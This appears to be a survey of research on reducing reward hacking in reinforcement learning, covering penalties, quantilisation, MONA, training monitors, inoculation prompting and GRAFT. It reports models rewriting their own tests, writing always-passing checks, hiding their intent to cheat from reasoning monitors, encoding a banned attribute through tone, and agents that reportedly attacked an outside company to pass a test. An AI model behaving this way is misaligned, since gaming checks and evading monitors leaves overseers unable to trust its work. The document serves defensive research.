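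The most common restraint is the KL penalty, under which training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence. The ideal policy weights each answer's starting probability by exp(reward/β). If one answer scores a point more than another, training therefore multiplies the odds in its favour by exp(1/β), which is about 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. With a very large β the policy hardly changes, and as β approaches zero it comes to produce only the highest-scoring answers.

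Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a small open model, Pythia 1B, to write summaries, and used a larger reward model to measure true quality. With β at 0.001, quality collapsed. With β at 0.01, quality still peaked at a KL divergence of about 100 before declining. By the end, the larger model scored the trained policy's summaries above human-written ones 21 percent of the time, compared with 15.7 percent for the starting model.

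A larger β would have constrained the policy more, but the penalty can fail even when β is sensible. When the score's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can gain a huge reward with almost no divergence. The penalty can also miss small changes that add up when a policy takes many actions in a row.

### Stopping early

Another option is to stop training before true quality falls, which is easy with a trustworthy control score. Karwowski and colleagues derived a stopping rule that works without such a score and needs only an upper limit on how wrong the proxy can be.

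In their geometry, each reward is a direction in the space of policies. Let θ be the largest angle that the designer thinks possible between the proxy and the true reward. A step straight in the proxy's direction brings the greatest possible gain in proxy return per unit of distance, while a step along a wall brings less. Training should stop when

gain per unit of distance < sin θ × greatest possible gain.

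Above this threshold, a step raises the true return under every possible true reward within θ, while below it, the step would lower the return under at least one of them.

In the earlier example of careful, showy and bad answers, the angle is about 22 degrees, so the threshold is 37 percent of the greatest gain. Training proceeds at the full rate until the bad answers are gone. Replacing careful answers with showy ones would then give only 19 percent of the greatest gain, so training stops with the true value at its peak of 8.9. If the designer had trusted the proxy too much and set θ to 10 degrees, the threshold would have been 17 percent and training would have continued until the true value fell to 8.

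The rule prevented every decline in the simulated worlds, but it reduced the reward by between 10 and 44 percent on average, depending on the type and size of the world. The loss arises because the rule stops training as soon as one possible true reward would fall, even if nearly all the others would keep rising. Without the rule, true return had declined in only about a fifth of the trials, so stopping early could not have helped in the rest. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the rule mainly where avoiding a decline is essential. They suggest estimating θ from expert judgements or from the amount of data behind a learned reward. Overestimating θ only stops training sooner, but underestimating it can remove the protection altogether.

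### Staying among familiar states

Under Skalse and colleagues' definition, almost every imperfect proxy is hackable. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a narrower definition based on a reference policy, called the base policy, such as a model of ordinary human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. A proxy is *correlated* if its correlation r with the true reward is positive over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

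The correlation requirement rules out scores that were never reasonable, such as the exact opposite of the true reward. Maximising that score would do harm, but nobody would call it a proxy. In *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, a talk on the paper, Laidlaw (2025) describes the base policy as the behaviour that the designer had in mind, or that produced the data for a learned reward.

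Comparing the result with the base policy gives a clear but lenient threshold for hacking. In the three-answer example, the true reward ends below its peak but above its starting value, so the training doesn't count as hacking. If the base policy is poor, training could exploit the score badly and still not count as hacking.

The definition leads to a guarantee. With gains measured in standard deviations under the base policy,

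true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r.

Here χ² is the *chi-squared divergence*. To compute it, we take each pair of state and action that the new policy visits and divide how often it occurs under the new policy by how often it occurs under the base policy. χ² is the average of these ratios over the new policy's visits, minus 1. If r is 0.8 and the proxy has risen by 1, the true reward has risen by at least 0.19 when χ² is 2, but may have fallen by as much as 0.25 when χ² is 4. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore subtract a multiple of √χ² from the proxy return during training. Under the theory, this multiple should be smaller when the correlation is higher.

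This penalty treats rare exploits much more severely than KL divergence does. When the earlier exploit rose from one answer in 10¹⁸ to one in 100,000, the KL divergence was about 0.0003, but χ² was about 100 million.

The penalty covers the states a policy reaches as well as the action it chooses in each state. In a simulation of insulin dosing, a policy could give slightly less insulin at each step and keep nearly the same action probabilities as the base policy, but over time the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can guarantee an improvement in true reward. Including states in the penalty makes no difference for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but it matters for agents that take many steps.

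Nobody can calculate the visit frequencies exactly in a large environment. So the researchers trained a second network to classify states and actions by which of the two policies produced them, and used its output to estimate the ratios.

They tested the penalty in five environments. The traffic, pandemic and insulin simulations came from Pan and colleagues' work, though the insulin simulation now used the patient's health as the true objective and a proxy that emphasised the cost of insulin. The chatbot test used a large reward model's score as the measure of true quality. The fifth environment was a grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes, and the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato appears watered. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, and higher is better.

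| Environment | No penalty | Base policy | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −57.4 | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −29.6 | −12.26 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −599 | −72.6 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 9.16 | 16.37 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Tomatoes | 2.35 | 5.86 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

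Without a penalty, every policy ended up worse than the base policy. With the χ² penalty, policies achieved about 85 percent of the improvement gained by training on the true reward in the traffic and insulin simulations, but only 11 percent in the pandemic simulation. Training on the true reward does not give an exact ceiling, as the tomato result shows. The usual KL penalty did fairly well in the traffic simulation but gave almost no improvement in the pandemic and insulin simulations.

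These figures show each penalty at its best, because the researchers picked the strength that gave it the highest true reward. A developer usually can't do that. However, the χ² penalty tended to work over a wider range of strengths, which makes a good strength easier to guess.

### Choosing at random from the best

A maximiser picks the action with the highest score, which is also the score most likely to contain a large error. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) presents *quantilisation*, an alternative proposed by the institute's Jessica Taylor. The designer chooses a trusted distribution of actions, such as what a careful person might do, and ranks the actions by score. The system then picks at random from the top fraction q.

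Suppose the trusted distribution consists of a million equally likely actions, 100 of which would cause a disaster that the score doesn't reflect. If each disaster counts as a harm of 1, the average harm is 0.0001. With q = 0.01, the system picks at random from the 10,000 actions with the highest scores. At worst, all 100 disastrous actions are among them, so the expected harm is 100/10,000, or 0.01. If a disastrous action had the top score, a maximiser would be certain to pick it, and the expected harm would be 1.

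Quantilisation makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution, so the expected hidden cost can grow by at most the same factor. With q = 0.01, that factor is 100. Best-of-n sampling has a similar limit of n, because an action can be chosen only if it is among the n drawn. Taylor proved that quantilisation gets the highest expected score of any method with the same limit on cost.

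How well quantilisation works depends on how rare cheats are in the trusted distribution. If 1 percent of the actions in it were cheats, roughly the rate METR first found in o3, the top 1 percent by score could all be cheats. Quantilisation is therefore better suited to preventing very rare disasters than common exploits.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that the guarantee also needs a cap on hidden benefits. Without one, large benefits and large harms could cancel out in the trusted distribution, so it would look harmless on average even if its top fraction contained only harms. In that case, only plain imitation of the trusted distribution keeps a guarantee.

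Carey then tried the method on three games with flawed scores. In Mountain Car, the score rewarded being far to the right instead of reaching the finish quickly. In Hopper, it rewarded a simulated robot for leaning forward, and in Video Pinball a player could keep scoring by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Carey's quantilisers learned from the highest-scoring human demonstrations. They achieved more true reward than the optimisers in all three games, but they clearly beat imitation of all the demonstrations only in Hopper, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. The guarantee applied only in Video Pinball, so the theory was a poor guide to where the method would help.

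MIRI notes that ordinary quantilisers also behave poorly in repeated games. With q = 0.1, a single choice can become up to ten times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution. These factors multiply over a series of choices, so ten in a row can make a particular sequence up to ten billion times as likely. Applying the method once to whole plans keeps the limit at ten, but the designer needs a trusted distribution of plans.

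*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies a related agent that explores every state, picks one at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold, and stays there. If 100 states pass the threshold and 5 of them have falsely high rewards, the agent has a 5 percent chance of picking one of those 5. The method fails if most of the states that pass have falsely high rewards.

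Choosing q is risky too. *Embedded Agency* warns that adjusting q can seem to improve performance while the risk grows, until the system fails, possibly without warning.

### Marking down uncertain scores

Staying close to a trusted policy penalises unusual answers, even those the evaluator judges correctly. *Pessimism* instead lowers the score where the evaluator is likely to be wrong. Penalising answers on which reward models disagree does this, but it requires training several reward models.

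Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, use a single reward model to improve best-of-n sampling. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features for typical answers. The network predicts familiar kinds of answer well and unfamiliar ones badly, so its error serves as a measure of uncertainty. The system keeps the answer with the highest value of

reward − λ × prediction error,

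where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Yu and colleagues trained the network only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and tested it on two harder benchmarks as well. Each cell in the table gives the best accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
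| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty helped on all three benchmarks. But on the harder ones, the best method was to ignore the reward and pick the most familiar-looking answer, so using the reward model there made the selection worse overall. Some of the penalty's benefit may come from lowering the rank of answers in the wrong format. In one example, it moved a wrong answer from 1st to 996th out of 1,000, and Yu and colleagues think this was probably because the answer didn't follow the required format.

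A full-sized prediction network had roughly half the prediction error of a small one, but using it lowered accuracy at large n from 82.2 to 80.2 percent. Yu and colleagues argue that the larger network could also predict the features of unfamiliar answers, so its error no longer distinguished them from familiar ones.

Ono and colleagues apply a similar idea during training. They start from each answer's *advantage*, its reward minus the average for its group. If the reward model gets the sign of the advantage wrong, training makes a good answer less likely or a bad one more likely.

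Their method, SignCert-PO, calculates how much the weights in the reward model's final layer would have to change to reverse the sign. This distance, Δ, is the size of the advantage divided by how far the answer's internal features are from the group's average. The method then multiplies the advantage by

1 − ε/Δ,

where ε is the size of error that the developer wants to guard against. If ε is 0.5, an answer with Δ = 2 keeps 75 percent of its effect on training, and one with Δ = 0.5 has no effect. If Δ is 0.25, the multiplier is −1, so training pushes the answer in the opposite direction. The method therefore does more than discount doubtful answers.

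With Pythia 1B and β = 0.01, SignCert-PO raised the final win rate against human summaries from 21 to 60 percent. According to the larger reward model, this was also better than stopping ordinary training at its peak. On AlpacaFarm, a test of following instructions, ordinary training reduced a Qwen model's win rate from 37.8 to 26.9 percent, while SignCert-PO raised it to 48.6. In one of six settings, SignCert-PO reached 66.0 percent, slightly below ordinary training at 66.9 and a competing method at 78.3. SignCert-PO added almost nothing to training time, and it helped most when the reward model had learned from few comparisons.

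SignCert-PO still needed the KL penalty, since quality collapsed at β = 0.001 with or without SignCert-PO. Like Laidlaw and colleagues, the researchers chose the settings for every method using the score that stood in for true quality.

### Approving each step in advance

Some exploits take several steps, with an early action that earns little by itself but makes a later reward easier to get. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove the incentive for such exploits. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes an action more likely if it leads to reward at any later step. MONA, short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, counts only

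immediate reward + approval,

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer gives it without seeing what actually happens. An agent can still learn a long plan this way, but only if each step makes sense to the overseer.

In one experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests and for a program that passed. With ordinary training, it wrote tests that were correct but so simple that bad programs passed them. MONA used the same rewards but gave the test-writing step no credit for the program's later success. The model trained with MONA scored lower in training but wrote programs that did better on hidden tests.

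In another experiment, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then make a decision from the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey the nationality through its tone, describing a teacher's finances more harshly when the applicant was English than when the same applicant was Welsh. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality did not catch this. The model trained with MONA made decisions that did not depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as possible without that information.

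The approval must not depend on the outcome. When the researchers based approval on what a fixed copy of the model decided after reading the rewritten application, the hidden signals returned. In the third experiment, an agent in a grid world could block a camera to earn a reward twice. Agents trained to plan further ahead learned to do this, but the fully short-sighted agent didn't. Karwowski and colleagues also found that true reward declined less severely with short-sighted training.

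MONA does not prevent exploits that take a single step. The programmer in the first experiment could still write code that only returns the outputs needed to pass its tests, and a chatbot could still flatter users. MONA also rules out good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. One example is Move 37 in AlphaGo's match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a mistake and later recognised as brilliant.

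Because of this drawback, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025. They thought developers could still detect and repair those systems' failures. That argument is weaker now that OpenAI's agents have attacked an outside company while trying to beat a test.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | What the developer has to trust or know | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
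| KL penalty | A good starting policy and scores without heavy tails | Improvements that need large changes in probability |
| Stopping by angle | An upper limit on the angle between proxy and true reward | 10–44 percent of the reward in small simulated worlds |
| χ² penalty on states | A good base policy and a rough idea of the proxy's correlation with the true reward | About 15 percent of the available improvement in two simulations and 89 percent in a third |
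| Quantilisation | A trusted distribution and a cap on hidden benefits | Anything the trusted distribution almost never includes |
| Pessimistic selection | That the evaluator's errors fall on unfamiliar answers | Good answers that look unusual |
| SignCert-PO | That wrong signs are easy to reverse | Little in its tests, at worst about 1 point against ordinary training |
| MONA | An overseer who can judge each step in advance | Good plans that the overseer doesn't understand |

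Methods that rely on a trusted policy give the strongest guarantees, but those guarantees are weak if the starting policy already uses the exploit. A language model trained on text about cheating on tests may already cheat often enough that a small change in probability would make cheating common. Pessimistic selection and SignCert-PO can allow larger improvements because they restrain only answers whose scores are doubtful, but they miss errors that the evaluator makes confidently on familiar answers, such as a consistent preference for long ones.

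Nearly all of these methods also have a setting that trades safety against improvement. Developers can't use the proxy reward to choose it, because relaxing the restraint raises that reward, so they need some measurements of true quality. A sample far too small to train on may be enough to choose a single number such as β or q.

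## Catching and discouraging shortcuts during training

Developers often catch some exploits during training by running a *monitor*, a program or second model that reads the policy's answers and flags those that look like cheating. They then have to decide how training should treat the flagged answers. Penalising them is the obvious choice and works well in some experiments, but in others it teaches the model to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

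### A model that rewrote its own tests

One open-source environment allows a direct comparison of the options. Its builders trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on about 1,000 LeetCode programming problems. In each prompt, they told the model that a function called run_tests() would check its solution, but not that it could replace this function by defining its own run_tests().

Before training, the model tried this in 0.09 percent of its answers. In every run without countermeasures, the exploit took over within about 80 to 100 steps. In evaluation, the trained model used it in 79 percent of answers, and in another 14 percent it wrote a correct program but replaced the tests anyway. Some of its replacements tested nothing, while others checked only the examples in the problem statement. The evaluation used different names for the test function, so the exploit did not depend on a single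 name.

The builders tried two ways of handling flagged answers. One subtracted a penalty equal to the reward for a correct program, and the other discarded the answer so that it had no effect on training. They combined each with several monitors: a perfect monitor that used hidden tests to identify the cheating, a *probe* (a simple classifier) that read the model's internal activity, and a judge model, Claude Haiku 4.5, that read the answers. They trained each combination three times and compared the coding results with those of clean runs, which used the same problems without the loophole.

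| Monitor | Hacking when flagged answers lose reward | Hacking when training discards flagged answers | Coding performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | About 0% | 0.9% | Better than the clean runs |
| Probe | 0% | One of three runs learned to hack | Better than with the judge |
| Judge model | Mostly suppressed | Two of three runs learned to hack | Clearly worse than with the other monitors |

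Discarding was less reliable because it does not discourage habits that accompany the hack. The monitor did not flag correct programs that also replaced the tests, so those answers earned full reward and the habit kept spreading. Filtering likewise did not stop ether0 from drifting from one foreign script to another. Discarding also leaves fewer answers to learn from. If a monitor discards 240 of 256 answers and misses eight hacks, those eight are half of what remains. Something like this happened in one run with the judge.

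A monitor also flags some honest answers, and the coding results were worse with less accurate monitors. At equal accuracy, discarding flagged answers did about 2 percentage points less damage than penalising them, because a penalty discourages everything in an honest answer. But accuracy alone is a poor guide to how well a monitor will suppress hacking. During training the judge was right only about half the time, yet it caught 85 to 95 percent of hacks. Most of its errors were false alarms, so they did more to worsen the coding than to help the cheating.

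### How large a penalty has to be

The builders also took the perfect monitor and made it wrong at random 10 percent of the time. With penalties, hacking then averaged 15 percent, because one of the three runs learned the exploit. The rewards explain how. An answer in the right format earned 0.5 points, and passing the tests earned another 3. A hack therefore earned 3.5 points if the monitor missed it and 0.5 if the monitor caught it, an average of

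0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8.

A failed honest attempt earned 0.5 points, which was less than the average for cheating, so the model scored higher by cheating on problems it could not solve. If a successful cheat earns G points more than an honest failure and the monitor catches a share q of cheats, the penalty must exceed G/q to make cheating score worse on average. Here G/q was 3.33, so the penalty of 3 was too small. A penalty of 4 would have lowered the average score for cheating to −0.1, but it would also have taken more points from honest answers that were wrongly flagged.

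Training may not find an exploit even when there is an incentive to cheat. A monitor that was right only 70 percent of the time left a larger incentive, yet no run that combined it with penalties ended with a hacking rate above 20 percent. Chance probably decided some of the results, because hacking was rare at the start and each setting had only three runs.

*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses the incentives of agents that earn reward for completing a mission and lose some when a monitor catches them breaking a safety rule. If breaking the rule still earns more reward on average, training favours treating the rule as an obstacle to get around rather than as evidence of what people want. Baum adds that more training can then make an agent less safe by making it better at evading the monitor. The analysis does not show how often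 training produces such an agent.

### The monitor as a second proxy

The G/q rule assumes that every cheat is equally likely to be caught, but real monitors tend to miss particular kinds of cheating. If a monitor never catches one kind, q is zero for that kind and no penalty is large enough to deter it. The proxy reward is now the original score minus the monitor's penalty, and the policy can raise it either by working honestly or by cheating in ways the monitor misses.

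In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on Countdown, a game of combining listed numbers, each used once, to reach a target. The model returned both a solution and the function that tested it. It could cheat by writing a test that always passed, by removing the check that each number was used once, or by substituting an easier problem. A monitor caught every always-passing test but no other cheat. With a penalty for flagged answers, the model stopped writing always-passing tests, so the monitor no longer detected any cheating. However, the model still removed the number check in about 26 percent of its answers, and changing the size of the penalty made little difference.

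The researchers deliberately chose settings in which penalties fail this way, so the 26 percent is not an estimate of what happens in ordinary training. The LeetCode experiments give weaker signs of evasion. In runs that ended in hacking, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 points over the run. In one such run, answers grew to over 1,000 tokens, and the judge was much worse at assessing long answers. Too few runs ended in hacking to rule out coincidence.

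Monitors that read a model's internal activity may be harder to evade. In the LeetCode runs, the probe was right about 80 percent of the time, but it worked better as a penalty than the monitor that was right 90 percent of the time. The probe may have detected early signs of cheating that the other monitor's definition left out. Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, prepared a monitor on an early checkpoint of a coding model, without showing it any examples of hacking by a model. The monitor still detected hacking in a later checkpoint, after reinforcement learning had made it common. Qu also used the monitor to guide training, which reduced hacking and produced more honest successes than unguided training. However, using such a monitor to guide training can also reward the policy for changing the internal activity that the monitor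 reads.

### Penalising what a model writes

A model's written reasoning can help reveal cheating because it sometimes includes the plan to cheat. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). With GPT-4o as the monitor, they caught about 95 percent of instances of two common coding hacks when it had access to the reasoning, and about 60 percent when it had only the model's actions.

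They then added the monitor's verdict to the reward. This improved the model's behaviour after a little optimisation, but after more, the model still cheated at a significant rate while no longer revealing its intention to cheat in its reasoning.

Google later reported a similar result in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). In one training run, it mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Counting only the openly discussed shortcuts would have made the penalty seem effective.

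A likely reason is that many shortcuts need little planning. A model can replace a test function without first writing that it will, so it loses no reward by leaving the admission out. An exploit that takes many steps of reasoning should be harder to hide. In the same document, Google cites the accident as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. People can still read the reasoning and fix the faulty task, and this gives the model no direct incentive to remove the evidence from its reasoning.

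### Giving permission to cheat

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) change the training prompts to explicitly request the unwanted behaviour, for example by telling the model to hard-code a solution that passes the tests. Developers remove the instruction before they use the model.

The hope is that the model learns to cheat when told to, and not as a general habit. If the instruction already makes cheating likely, rewarding a cheat changes the weights only a little further. The instruction also changes what the cheating means, because a model that hard-codes an answer on request is doing what it was told.

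Inoculation has two possible benefits, and the better supported is that it can keep shortcuts from leading to wider misconduct. In Anthropic's 2025 experiments, giving models permission to hack largely prevented that spread. The Decoder reports that strict instructions against hacking had the reverse effect, making models more likely to sabotage work and lie. A model that cheats despite a ban practises disobeying as well as cheating. The Decoder also reports that Anthropic has used inoculation in training Claude.

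The other possible benefit is that the finished model cheats less. Wichers and colleagues found that inoculated models learned less unwanted behaviour in four settings, but the results from reinforcement learning are mixed. In the LeetCode environment, some inoculated models rarely hacked in evaluation, while others learned the exploit almost completely. The prompt that best prevented hacking described the loophole in detail, and it also reduced coding performance the most. Ward and colleagues tried several prompts on Countdown, and the best one reduced hacking but did not eliminate it.

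Inoculation can also make hacking worse. If a model would almost never try an exploit, reinforcement learning may not find it, but instructing the model to use it produces many successful examples, as prompting did for EleutherAI's models. If the model then uses the exploit without the instruction, the developer has taught it a cheat it might never have found. Inoculation therefore makes most sense when the model is likely to find the exploit anyway.

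### Putting the cheating where developers can remove it

In October 2026 Anthropic published GRAFT, a method that lets a model cheat during training and then removes part of what it learned. Hu, Ward and colleagues, most of them from the research programme MATS, describe it in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (2026). GRAFT adds two groups of new neurons to the model. Ordinary answers train both groups, but answers that the monitor flags train only the second, at double strength. After training, the developer deletes the second group.

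The monitor determines which neurons learn from an answer and, in the basic version, never changes the reward, so undetected cheating gets no more reward than detected cheating. In the Countdown experiment, the model wrote always-passing tests in up to 38 percent of its answers during training. Deleting the second group of neurons reduced every kind of cheating almost to zero, including kinds the monitor could not detect. The model also solved about 16 percentage points more of the problems than before training. When the researchers trained both groups on every answer and then deleted one, the model still cheated about 22 percent of the time.

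The undetectable cheats probably never spread in this experiment because the model was already earning full reward with the detectable one. That cannot be the whole explanation, since GRAFT also worked in some small test environments where the model kept using undetectable cheats throughout training. The deleted neurons may have learned something general about cheating. If they learn only the cheats that the monitor flags, deleting them will not remove the others.

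GRAFT often did worse on the intended task than a penalty did. In some settings, the model ended up producing only cheats during training, so there were no honest answers to reinforce. The method usually needs some training with the second group switched off, preferably on tasks without loopholes. The reinforcement learning tests used simple monitors and models of up to 8 billion parameters.

In a separate test, Qwen3-32B learned computer tasks by imitating recorded attempts, half of which contained cheating. When a prompt then told it to cheat, the GRAFT version did so on none of 99 tasks, while a version trained only on honest attempts did so on about 30 percent. Without that prompt, most methods led to cheating on fewer than 5 percent of tasks, so GRAFT's advantage in ordinary use was unclear. (As Ward and colleagues point out, a model that refuses to cheat when a user asks for it is also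 disobeying an instruction.)

### Optimising a prompt instead of weights

Reinforcement learning stores what a model learns in billions of weights that nobody can read directly. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, keep the weights fixed and use a program called GEPA to optimise the written instructions given to the model. One model attempts a batch of tasks under the current instructions, and a stronger model reads the attempts and their rewards and proposes a revision. If the revision gets a higher reward on the same batch, GEPA scores it on separate tasks and adds it to a pool of candidates for further revision.

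They tried this in three environments with flawed rewards. In the first, half of the multiple-choice questions came with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and only the hinted answer earned reward. In the second, the reward favoured agreeing with a user's delusion if the user seemed to trust AI. In the third, the model had to write a chain of linked words and critique each link, but an honest critique could lead the grader to reject the chain.

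Instructions that led to frequent hacking usually described the exploit in plain language, while models trained by reinforcement learning to use the same exploits mentioned them less consistently in their reasoning. Instructions also contain rules that apply to every task, not just what the model wrote about one. Developers can edit the instructions too, and when a language model deleted the passages describing the exploit, hacking fell and the true reward rose.

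The set-up favoured the method in several ways. Biddulph and Carroll chose exploits that a model can carry out without written reasoning, so the model had little need to mention them in its reasoning. Most of their experiments told the optimiser to look for hacking strategies, though a smaller comparison without that request gave results in the same direction. The model that cleaned the instructions was also told which exploit to remove.

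Reinforcement learning needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many model calls as GEPA to finish, but it still performed better. Biddulph and Carroll tried to combine the two methods by supplying GEPA with examples from a model trained with reinforcement learning. Even a developer who intends to train the weights could first run GEPA on a new environment, read the instructions it produces, and fix the exploits they describe.

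### Limiting the direction of updates

A penalty on KL divergence limits how far a model's outputs move. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, instead limit the direction in which its weights can move. They first train the model briefly on clean examples and record the change in each weight matrix. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits this change into simple parts, each with a size and a direction in which it shifts the layer's output. The method keeps the K largest parts. During reinforcement learning, it replaces each proposed update G with

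U Λ Uᵀ G,

where the columns of U are the K trusted directions and Λ weights each by its share of their combined size. Anything in G that lies outside those directions disappears.

The idea came from comparing training runs. In a clean run, the main directions of change at steps 20 and 80 were similar, with an average similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical. In a run that learned to hack, the average was about 0.2 lower, and in some layers the similarity was below 0.1. Lower similarity may be a sign of hacking, but a model that learns a legitimate new skill might change direction too.

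The researchers tested the method on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using mathematics problems whose prompts contained a loophole. The table gives the true reward, which they measured on problems without the loophole. One comparison method, sharpness-aware minimisation, favours solutions that still work when the weights change slightly.

| Method | Peak | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
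|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| 1 trusted direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| 5 trusted directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| 10 trusted directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

The last column makes the looser versions look better than they are. Two passes take about 190 steps at this batch size, and the runs with 5 and 10 directions avoided hacking only until about step 200. With one direction, the model did not reach the hacking stage within 400 steps. So the limit delays hacking, and a tighter limit delays it longer but leaves the model less room to learn. The study covers one small model and one loophole, and is presented as preliminary. The method also needs clean examples that point towards the skill the developer wants, which may be hard to find for tasks that people cannot yet do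 well.

### Appeals, confessions and audits

A proposal from August 2026 borrows ideas from legal systems, because courts also have to reach verdicts without an infallible source of truth. Its first measure is a right of appeal, which would let an agent stop and contest an impossible task or a faulty verifier. The agent would have to attach evidence that someone can check, such as proof that a file is missing, and state the probability that the appeal will succeed. A proper scoring rule would reward accurate probabilities. According to the proposal, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had tasks whose necessary files were missing, and they had no way to report this.

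That rule would discourage exaggerated appeals but not pointless ones. An agent that files a hopeless appeal and gives it no chance of success gets a perfect Brier score, so the system would also need to limit appeals or penalise each one.

The verifier would also train against the policy and keep an archive of past exploits, so that a cheat that worked once would be less likely to work again. After each task, a separate phase would reward the agent for accurately confessing any cheating. That reward must not affect how the agent learns to do the task, or the agent might cheat to have something to confess. A second verifier with more time and computing power would settle disagreements between the confession and the first verifier, and would audit some cases at random, even when both reported that nothing was wrong.

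The proposal includes no experiments, and the evidence for its parts is uneven. OpenAI has trained models to confess, and they usually admitted it when they had broken their instructions. Work on forecasting shows that proper scoring rules can train a language model to give well-calibrated probabilities. Rentschler and Roberts kept training stable by giving the evaluator the right answers to a small share of problems, which supports occasional audits, at least where auditors can establish the truth. Using several verifiers helps when their errors differ, but Eisenstein and colleagues found exploits that fooled a whole ensemble. The nearest evidence for appeals comes from search agents that earn a separate reward for declining to answer. Declining is much simpler than proving that a task is broken, and this evidence does not show whether an agent that could appeal would do so when cheating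 earns more reward.
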